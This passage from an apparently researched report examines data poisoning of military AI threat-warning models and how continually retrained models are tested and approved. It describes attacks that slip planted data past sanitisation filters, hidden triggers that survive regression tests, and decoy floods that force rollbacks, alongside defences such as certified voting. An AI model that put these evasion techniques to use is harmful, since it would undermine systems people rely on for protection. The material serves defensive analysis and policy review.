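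The damage an attacker can do depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. In one of the paper's proofs, each event has a single measurement whose sign gives the answer. An attacker who adds one planted example for every ten clean ones can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples, even if the only defence is the size filter. In another proof, there are 10,000 measurements and each event gives information about only one. The same attacker then has a more than 99% chance of causing errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. Recognising vehicles in imagery is probably closer to the harder task, although the paper did not study neural networks.

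An attacker can also design the planted data to evade the filter. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters, including the slab and distance filters, on classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary. None of the older attacks they tried got past the filters, but their new ones evaded all five. Adding planted examples equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate of a spam detector from 3% to 24%, and that of a program that judges film reviews from 12% to 29%.

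One of the five filters discards any example that is far from its fifth-nearest neighbour. Six planted examples pass it if they are close together, because each has five near neighbours. The attack program searches for the most damaging examples that stay within the cutoff of filters based on class averages. The attackers in these tests knew the clean data, the training method and the test set, which a foreign military would rarely know. But decoys that closely imitate armed drones would pass the same filters without any calculation.

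The slab filter did well in one study and badly in the other. This may be partly because Koh and colleagues fitted their filters to data that already included the poison, whereas Wang and colleagues fitted theirs to protected data. Developers of a warning system could likewise protect their data by calculating the averages from verified recordings, but they would need to update the averages as the traffic changed.

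### Limits on influence

Poison that gets past the filters does less damage if no single example can change the model much. During training, each example produces a proposed change to the weights, and clipping shortens any change that exceeds a set length. If the limit is 1 and a planted example would have moved the weights by 12, the attacker needs 12 such examples for the same effect. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists such limits among the methods for training on possibly poisoned data.

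Many small changes in the same direction still add up. In the classifier that Wang and colleagues studied, the size filter was the weakest defence. It had much the same effect as clipping, because smaller measurements produce smaller changes. Slower learning helps. By their formula, halving the size of each update roughly doubles the number of planted examples the attacker needs when the permitted measurements are small. It also roughly doubles the number of honest verdicts needed to teach the model about a new threat.

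Koh and colleagues found that increasing regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning. A heavily regularised model may have to move its whole decision boundary to fit a few strange examples, whereas a more flexible model can fit them without changing its other answers.

Robust averages, such as the median, limit the influence of an entire unit. In the 20-unit network, 18 units report that 30% of their alarms on a certain signature proved right, and two units with corrupted records report 0%. The mean falls to 27%, but the median, the middle value when the reports are in order, is still 30%. If the honest reports instead ranged from 21% to 38% in steps of one point, the two zeros would lower the median from 29.5% to 28.5% and the mean from 29.5% to about 26.6%.

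The median fails once most units are corrupted. If ten of the 20 units report 0% and the rest report 30%, it falls to 15%, and with an eleventh it falls to zero. Instead of corrupting units, an enemy can fly decoys past all 20, which lowers the confirmation rate that each one accurately reports. Even without an attack, the median can miss a local change. If three coastal units encounter a new drone and their confirmation rate jumps to 80%, the network's median stays at 30%.

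None of these limits is designed to stop a rare hidden trigger. A cap on each source's share of the data might not have stopped the 250 poisoned documents in the tests by Souly and colleagues.

### Votes among separately trained models

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proved a guarantee that holds whatever the planted data look like. Their method divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only that example, so adding examples can't move the others. Each planted example therefore enters only one part and can change only one vote.

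With 50 models, a track might receive 38 votes for "hostile" and 12 for "harmless". If an enemy corrupts 12 of the models that voted "hostile", the result is still 26 to 24. A thirteenth would produce a tie at 25 each. In general, if the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result survives any r planted or deleted examples as long as:

r < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another. If the developers count ties as alarms, the result in this case is still an alarm when a thirteenth model is corrupted.

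Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee also covers hidden triggers, if the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the examples. Levine and Feizi tested it on handwritten digits, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and German traffic signs. The last column of the table shows how many images can be planted or deleted with the vote still provably correct for half of the test images.

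| Task | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
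| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are so easy to learn that the combined vote of 1,200 models is still accurate when each is trained on only about 50 images. On the photographs, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 reduced accuracy and weakened the guarantee, because poorly trained models disagree more. Even in the best result for photographs, the guarantee covers only nine poisoned images in 50,000.

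The results are much better if the attacker can change labels but not images. All the models can then learn general visual features from the whole unlabelled collection before each learns the labels in its own part. On the photographs, 1,000 models were 89% accurate and withstood 392 false labels. This variant would suit a network with trustworthy recordings and some corrupt verdicts. It does not protect against staged events, because they add new recordings.

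Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Wang and Feizi divided 1.28 million small images among 16 models, each narrower than the single model they replaced. Total training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9, but classifying 50,000 images took about six to eight times as long.

A warning system would run short of confirmed alarms first. The radar network in the earlier examples collects about 855 in 90 days, so each of 50 models would receive about 17. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest workable number of models by dividing the number of examples by the number each model needs to learn the task. If a radar model needs 200 confirmed alarms, those 90 days can support only four models, and even a unanimous vote of four can withstand only one planted example. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoned data any defence can withstand. If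 the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit when the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data, so a much better method may not exist.

The guarantee also weakens when records of one event end up in several parts of the data. A decoy flight might leave records from three radars and a camera, and the formula would probably send each to a different part. Four flights could then corrupt 16 models, but the result of the 38 to 12 vote is guaranteed only if no more than 12 are corrupted. Developers can prevent this by grouping each flight's records before dividing the data, if they can tell which records belong together.

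Reusing examples does no harm if developers plan for it. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a method that gives each example to several models in a fixed pattern. Because the pattern is known, developers can count how many votes any example might change, and the resulting guarantee is stronger than when each model gets a separate part of the data. A shared starting point is more dangerous, because if all 50 models begin as copies of one poisoned network, the enemy may have influenced every vote before the data were divided.

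Nor can voting withstand a flood. The 500 decoy flights would put about ten in each of the 50 parts.

### Comparison with a frozen model

Developers can compare an updated model with a frozen model, an earlier version that no longer learns. They run both on a trusted test set of verified examples kept apart from the operational data.

An attack that targets one type of threat may barely change the overall detection rate. Suppose the test set contains 400 hostile recordings, and the frozen model detects 380 of them, or 95%. An enemy has taught the updated model to ignore one type of missile, which appears in five of the recordings. Detections fall to 375, or 93.75%, and this drop of 1.25 points looks like chance because the standard error of the detection rate is about 1.1 points. If developers list the results by type of threat, they can easily see that the updated model missed all five recordings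 of that missile.

Small losses can also accumulate when each version is compared only with the one before it. If a test allows the detection rate to fall by one percentage point per release, eight releases at 90-day intervals can lower it from 95% to 87% in two years. Developers can avoid this by also comparing every release with one fixed reference version.

The frozen model can also keep running on live data. If it would raise 110 alarms a day and the updated model raises only 90 of those, analysts can start with the 20 that the updated model missed or dropped. Checking some of them ensures that the system still receives verdicts on a signature that the enemy is trying to hide. However, the list will also include false alarms that the update correctly removed, and it will grow as the frozen model becomes outdated.

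Both comparisons can miss a hidden trigger that appears in neither the test recordings nor the live data. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), an announcement from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes a similar attack. An intruder alters the retraining data so that a model fails in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. Testers can add possible triggers to recordings of known threats and see whether the scores drop sharply, but they have to guess what the trigger is.

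### Repairing a poisoned model

Developers who discover poisoning have to find the planted data and remove its influence while keeping the system running. Signed records make the search much easier if the planted data came through one unit or one stolen key. Otherwise, developers can retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out a different group of records each time, and see which omission restores the missing alarms. They can't rely on the planted examples looking odd or fitting the model badly, since Koh and colleagues built attacks that show neither sign.

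Deleting the planted records does not change the weights. The surest remedy is to retrain from a clean starting point without them, which may take days for a large network. If separate models were trained on 50 parts of the data and the planted examples fell into three of those parts, only three models need retraining. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* also mentions a shortcut against hidden triggers, which identifies suspicious examples early in training and then adjusts the weights to undo what the model learned from them.

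Restoring an earlier version is the quickest response, but it may mean going back a long way. If the enemy began planting data 200 days ago and new versions came out 10, 100, 190 and 280 days ago, the newest clean version is from 280 days ago. Its training data includes nothing on weapons that have appeared since. Developers also have to keep the old versions and protect them from the same intruder.

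Some damage remains even after a poisoned update is perfectly deleted. If the poisoned model ignored a signature for six months, there are no verdicts on that signature from that period to restore. Labels that the model supplied for later training, and notes that an assistant wrote from its outputs, also have to be traced and removed.

### New tactics that look like poison

Every defence that slows a system's learning from an enemy's false data also slows its learning from true data. A filter may discard a new weapon as an anomaly, and a median is unaffected by a threat that only three units have met. The voting guarantee has the same effect because it applies to any change in the data, including a correct one. A 38-to-12 vote for "harmless" that can withstand 12 planted examples can also withstand 12 genuine warnings.

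Dividing the training data by time can delay a system's response to a new threat by months. Wang and Feizi mention a form of voting in which each model learns from a different period, which protects against attacks that begin too late or end too soon to change the vote. A warning system could use 50 models, each trained on a different week. Suppose an enemy introduced a drone that all 50 classified as harmless, and each week a new model that correctly classified it as hostile replaced the oldest one. The vote would be tied after 25 weeks, and "hostile" would win a majority after 26. A system that learned from only the latest 100 verdicts might respond within days but, as calculated earlier, about 34 harmless flights could mislead it.

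Developers can partly resolve this conflict by letting evidence of danger raise the scores quickly and requiring more evidence, over a longer period, before lowering them. The reason is that an enemy loses little by staging a harmless flight, whereas a convincing attack uses up a weapon and reveals a capability. But an enemy could exploit this rule by disguising a few armed drones as crop sprayers. The system could then learn to raise an alarm on every crop sprayer in the region, leaving the crews less time for other alarms.

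A temporary rule can cover a new tactic while the central team investigates it. The team could order an alarm on the new signature the same day and have the order expire after 30 days. The model's weights would change only after the team had evidence that the enemy was unlikely to have staged, such as captured equipment or readings from a different kind of sensor. This works when somebody has already noticed the new tactic, but a slow change that no one notices may prompt neither the rule nor the investigation.

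### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on attacks against AI. *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) set out a 48-month effort to explain why models are vulnerable, develop defences against broad classes of attack, and test them in realistic scenarios. It covered poisoned training data and excluded research aimed only at particular attacks. Levine and Feizi cite the programme's announcement number in their acknowledgements, so certified voting seems to be at least partly a product of GARD.

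The programme also published tools for testing defences. DARPA (2021) released Armory, a platform for running repeatable attacks. It uses a software library that covers both poisoning and evasion. Google Research contributed a set of deliberately flawed defences for researchers to practise on. DARPA noted that developers often expect a defence to work against many attacks, then find that it fails when an attack changes slightly. The older filters failed in the same way when Koh and colleagues designed attacks to get past them.

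By March 2024 DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, gave two examples of the attacks that GARD addressed, both of them evasion rather than poisoning: noise added to sensor data, and a sticker that might make a model mistake a tank for a school bus. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. There seems to be no public evidence that GARD's tools protect the retraining of any system in service.

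DARPA announced the SABER programme in March 2025 to find out how well these attacks work outside the laboratory. DARPA's *SABER* states that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The programme is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and plans two nine-month exercises, one against autonomous ground vehicles and one against drones. Each includes a working pipeline for retraining the models. The red team starts without passwords, model weights or planted backdoors, so it has to break in before it can poison anything. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, the attackers had that access from the start.

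*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for the arms maker BAE Systems. DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the exercises. The red team aims to slow the vehicles and make the drones fail their missions, so any results may show more about how easily an enemy could reach a training database than about how poisoned verdicts change a system's alarms.

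## Testing and approving a system that keeps changing

A test result applies to the model version that testers examined. If developers retrain the model a week later, the old result is evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two behave alike. Armed forces therefore have to decide how often a warning system may change and what each new version has to pass. The evidence on these questions comes mostly from official rules and calculations. No armed force appears to have published test results for a warning model that kept changing in service.

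### Three ways to release updates

The slowest way to update a model is to freeze it and replace it at intervals, as the 18th Airborne Corps did on its 90-day cycle for Maven. Suppose developers cut off the training data every 90 days, then spend 30 days training and testing the new version. A new type of drone that appears at a random moment will fly for an average of 45 days before the next cut-off and another 30 before the release, so crews wait about 75 days for a version trained on it. In return, testers get a month with a version that doesn't change, and crews can go back to a previous version they know well.

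With an update gate, a changed model enters service as soon as it passes a fixed set of checks. If developers submit a version every week and the checks take two days, the average delay falls to 5.5 days. Two days is long enough to replay stored recordings through the model, but not to fly hundreds of target drones past a radar.

Under free online updating within fixed limits, the model changes after every verdict, and testers approve the limits instead of testing each version. This can work well for the two-number correction described earlier. Suppose the system may choose any shift *a* between −1 and 0.5, with the slope fixed at 1 and the alarm threshold at 0.20. A track then needs a raw score of about 40% to raise an alarm at −1, and about 13% at 0.5. Lowering the shift can only remove alarms, so testers can measure missed threats at −1 and false alarms at 0.5, and no permitted setting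 will do worse on either measure.

In the earlier radar example, a threshold of 0.40 reduced detection from 95% to 80%. Whoever approves these limits accepts that the system may detect as few as 80% of hostile tracks. The shift of −1.56 calculated for that radar is outside the limits, so the system would stop at −1 until a person approved a larger change.

Testers can't try a few extreme settings of a network with millions of weights and infer how the rest will perform, because no single setting is the worst one for every threat.

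| Method | Average delay | Evidence before use | Way back after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, replaced every 90 days | 75 days | Trials of the exact version | The previous release |
| Update gate, with a new version every week | 5.5 days | Stored recordings and short live comparisons | The last version that passed |
| Free online updating within limits | Hours or days, once enough verdicts arrive | Tests of the limits only | A saved copy or the approved starting point |

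A warning system can combine these methods. It could adjust *a* freely within limits, while new weights have to pass a gate.

### How many threats a test needs

Suppose a commander wants 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of threats. If it missed exactly 1%, the probability of no misses in n independent trials would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 trials. The model therefore has to detect all 299 threats. The rule of three, explained earlier, gives 300. If the model misses one threat, the testers need 473 trials in total for the same confidence, and if it misses two, they need 628.

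A good model can easily fail this test. One that misses 0.5% of threats, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. A model that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. The radar model in the example misses 5%, so it would miss about 15 of the 299 and almost certainly fail.

The calculation also treats all threats as one group. If testers divide 300 trials equally among six kinds of threat, each kind gets 50. Fifty trials without a miss support only the claim that the model misses fewer than 5.8% of threats of that kind. Similar trials also add little evidence. If the 300 recordings come from 30 flights, with ten from each, and the model always scores recordings from the same flight alike, the test has only 30 independent trials and supports a miss rate below about 9.5%.

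Every substantive update needs its own evidence. Fresh trials would take about 1,200 threats a year for four releases and about 15,600 for weekly releases. A test range that could fly ten target drones a day would need 30 days for each version, which is the whole testing period in the 90-day cycle. Weekly updates would be impossible at that rate unless testers accepted weaker evidence.

Confirmed alarms from operations can't simply replace these trials, so testers still need flights by friendly drones. The example network collects almost 300 confirmed alarms a month, but they cover only threats that an earlier version detected, so a new version with the same blind spots could get a perfect score on them.

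False alarms are far easier to measure than missed threats because harmless tracks are common. If a new version doubled the network's false alarms from 100 to 200 a day, testers would notice within a day. A fast approval process will therefore tend to have good evidence about false alarms and poor evidence about missed threats, which favours updates that make the system raise fewer alarms.

### Reusing the same trials

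Testers could record 300 threats once and replay them for every new version. This works well when only the threshold or the shift *a* has changed, because the model's stored scores show which recordings would still raise an alarm. If the weights have changed, testers have to run the recordings again, and the results become less informative each time developers learn from them.

Suppose a version misses 3% of threats, including nine of the 300 recordings used to test it. The developers study those nine and retrain the model until it detects them. The next version detects all 300, although it may still miss nearly 3% of other threats. Testing ten versions on the same recordings also provides less evidence than 3,000 separate trials, because a weapon that is absent from the recordings is absent from all ten tests.

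Submitting many versions weakens the evidence even if the developers never see the recordings. A version that misses exactly 1% of threats has a 5% chance of passing 299 trials by luck. If developers submit 20 such versions with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Testers can compensate by using 597 trials, which cuts each version's chance to 0.25% and keeps the chance that any of the 20 passes at or below 5%. That limit holds only if the testers report only "pass" or "fail" and replace the recordings after the first pass.

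American rules include part of this protection. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), developers and testers share one set of test data, but testers also keep an independent set that developers never see. It shares no examples with the other sets, includes unfamiliar conditions, and should grow over time. Without additions, even a secret set would become outdated as an enemy introduced new weapons.

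Some tests need no verdicts. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model's outputs respond as expected to changes in its inputs. For example, a drone over open sea should get the same score whether it approaches from the north or the east, if the radar sees equally well in both directions. If the score changes, testers have found a fault in the model without needing to know whether the drone was hostile. However, a model that gives every drone the same wrong score would still pass.

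### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, a new version processes live data alongside the version in service, but its alarms go to a log instead of to the crew. Over 30 days, about 300 hostile tracks would pass through the example network, and the version in service would detect about 285. If the new version missed 12 of those 285, testers would see that it had lost about 4% of the detections. It might also detect some of the 15 threats that the version in service missed, but someone would have to investigate its extra alarms to find out whether they were real threats. In a month without hostile tracks, shadow running would provide almost no evidence about misses.

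Nobody acts on the new version's alarms during shadow running, so testers can't observe what would happen if someone did. Patrols still go where the current version's alarms direct them, so a feedback loop that the new version would cause can't begin until that version enters service. Testers also can't find out whether crews would believe the new version's alarms.

Staged release gives the new version to a few units before the rest. If two of the network's 20 units receive it and it fails, the other 18 still have the old one. The two units would meet about 30 hostile tracks in a month. If the new version misses 20% of them, about six will go undetected, compared with one or two under the old version. The crews may notice none of the six, because they give no verdict when the system raises no alarm. Developers can reduce this problem by leaving the old version running in the background at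 those two units, where it would raise an alarm on at least four or five of the six on average.

A quiet border post is a safe place to introduce an update, but it yields little evidence of how well the update works. A busy sector yields evidence faster, but a bad update there puts more people at risk. An enemy who learned which units had the weaker version could also concentrate its attack on them.

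### Regression tests, version records and rollback

Regression tests, the usual defence against forgetting, check whether a new version can still do what earlier ones could. They can run automatically, so they suit an update gate. Every serious failure in service should be added as a test case. Passing the tests doesn't rule out a hidden trigger, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Rollback means restoring an earlier version after a failure. It requires a complete record of that version, including its weights, threshold, correction numbers, software, training data and test results. According to the Department of Defense's manual, training on the same inputs several times can produce different models, so developers have to save the finished model as well as the training data. The record should also show which version each unit was using at each moment, so that developers can tell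 which model missed a threat.

Free online updating makes this harder. If 20 units update separately and each saves one copy a day, they accumulate 7,300 versions a year. Saving two correction numbers takes almost no space, but saving a large neural network that often could take a lot. Copies trained at different posts may also respond differently to the same drone, so testing one gives limited evidence about the others.

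A unit may be able to restore the last approved version in minutes if it stores a copy on its own computers, but it may not get the version at all if it has to download it over a jammed link. The old version also has to work with the current sensors. If a radar upgrade has changed the measurements since that version was approved, the restored model may give poor scores even though nothing is wrong with its weights.

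Developers could make the system roll back automatically, for instance when false alarms exceed 200 a day. But an enemy could use about 100 decoys a day to force a return to a version whose weakness it already knew. Asking a person to approve the rollback prevents this but adds some delay. If no earlier version is good enough, the crew needs a simpler mode, such as fixed rules on speed and height.

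### The British rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) is the directive for every British defence project that includes AI. If developers expect a model to change in use, for example through online learning, the directive recommends that their plans explain how they will control the changes and maintain confidence in the system. After an update, it requires testers to check both old and new behaviour to make sure that the model has not drifted or suffered catastrophic forgetting.

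A project could therefore omit the recommended plan for online learning but would still have to test its updates. It must also have procedures for keeping a changing model's behaviour acceptable, and users must take part in testing after retraining. Someone must monitor how well the model performs and whether it is still operating in the conditions for which the ministry approved it.

Taken literally, the duty to test conflicts with unrestricted online updating, because every verdict creates an updated model. The ministry does not specify how large a change must be to require new tests. Developers could argue that testing a model at the limits set for its updates covers every version within them. This is convincing for a single shift in the scores, but not for unrestricted changes to a network's weights.

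The directive also sets no required miss rate, number of trials or monitoring interval. Each project team decides these in proportion to the risk. When AI replaces an older technology or a human decision, the team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. For a warning system, the team would need to know how many threats the older system or the human watch missed, which is often unknown.

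In the covering note, the ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools are still in development. The ministry says that teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply, but that projects must not adopt AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk.

### The American rules before the cuts

The American manual covers AI in most systems the Pentagon buys, including missile defence. Test plans have to state when, how and how often developers train each model, and whether training continues during the tests. That last detail matters because a model that learns during a trial may have changed by the end.

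The Department of Defense also requires test organisations to enable timely detection of data drift and to support ways to return to earlier versions or safer modes. Programme managers have to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Tests of how well a system survives attack must include data poisoning.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the warning models in this report do. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The plan was to add both once test methods matured. The manual therefore does not cover the language-model assistants in Maven, even if an analyst relies on one to decide which alarms to investigate.

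Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, adds reviews before development and before fielding. According to the 2025 guidebook, programmes should plan to recertify compliance with the directive as models change after fielding. They may also have to validate the data and the revised model again. An automatic gun that learned from its engagements would be a clear case for recertification. Software that only sends alarms to an analyst may not count as a weapon system.

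The Department of Defense says in the guidebook that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past", because military users expect continuous retraining. Evaluations therefore have to support conclusions about versions that nobody has tested. Test teams that normally shrink after a system enters service also have to stay in place, and their work will probably cost more and take longer. The guidebook is advice to testers and does not specify how much evidence is enough.

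### What still stands in the United States

The official position has changed since these documents appeared, and it is unclear whether the manual still applies in its 2024 form. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews afterwards. The update was due in September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon issued it.

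The office that wrote the manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number was back up to 45 by September. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, although some left because they had finished testing, merged or ended. The list affects how the manual works, because the office reviews requests for exceptions only from programmes on it.

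The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the cuts and found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Military Times notes that the auditors identified a risk that faults would go undetected but did not confirm a case. Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (August 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on weapons tests. Without them, outsiders may find it harder to judge that risk.

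The Chief Digital and AI Office, which is responsible for guidance on testing AI, is also short of staff. As of February 2026, its division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to a separate audit reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). As of April, 29 of the 64 measures in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

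The largest change in policy came in January 2026 with an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that slow the release of new systems. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Laws on operational testing remain in force, but the board could presumably waive rules that exist only in the manual. The strategy also requires the AI office to align all existing AI policy with it.

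The strategy requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy AI companies' newest models within 30 days of their public release. This deadline doesn't cover updates from a warning system's own alarms, but it could still affect a warning system that uses a language model, because replacing the model would make earlier tests less relevant.

### Speed and the cost of a bad update

The Department of War argues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants developers to collect operators' feedback "within days not years" and release updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The department's strategy requires measures of deployment speed, use and effect on missions, but its public text does not require anyone to count the threats that a system misses after an update.

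The argument for fast updates is strong when the enemy changes often. Suppose a model detects 95% of familiar drones but only 60% of a new design until an update arrives, and the enemy changes its design every 30 days. On the 90-day cycle, testing alone takes 30 days, so every new version is outdated when it enters service and detection stays at 60%. With the weekly gate, the model is outdated for about 5.5 days in every 30, and detection averages about 89%.

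Faster updating may also let through bad updates that careful testing would have caught. A bad update that detects only 30% of drones would have to be in service about 49% of the time to cancel the advantage of weekly releases. But if the enemy changes its design only once every three years, the slow cycle lowers average detection by just 2.4 percentage points, so a bad update could cancel the advantage of weekly releases by being in service for only 12 days a year.

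Counter-drone systems are probably closer to the first case, and nuclear missile warning to the second. The averages also leave out timing, which matters because a bad update might be in use during the only serious attack.

Counter-drone policy now favours speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. When tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Hegseth reissued the guidance in November as a "corrected copy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

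Two of the memo's rules could cause problems for a system that learns. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If new weights don't count as a material change, a model could change many times without another review. Officials must also accept tests that another service has already done. This saves time when both services have the same product, but their copies may differ if each has learned from its own alarms.

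War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* supports removing many of the old barriers but argues that the Pentagon now needs more capacity to evaluate AI. It warns that operators will learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has studied and then bypass it, so rushed approval could slow the adoption it was meant to speed up. The article adds that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations under the strategy, so removing barriers has not been enough to keep the work on schedule.

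Testing throughout development could reduce the conflict between speed and evidence. GAO recommended in a report that Pentagon policy require repeated testing, regular input from users and digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real equipment. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. A digital twin could supply thousands of simulated threats for each new version, but testers would still need real flights to check whether the simulated radar echoes were realistic.
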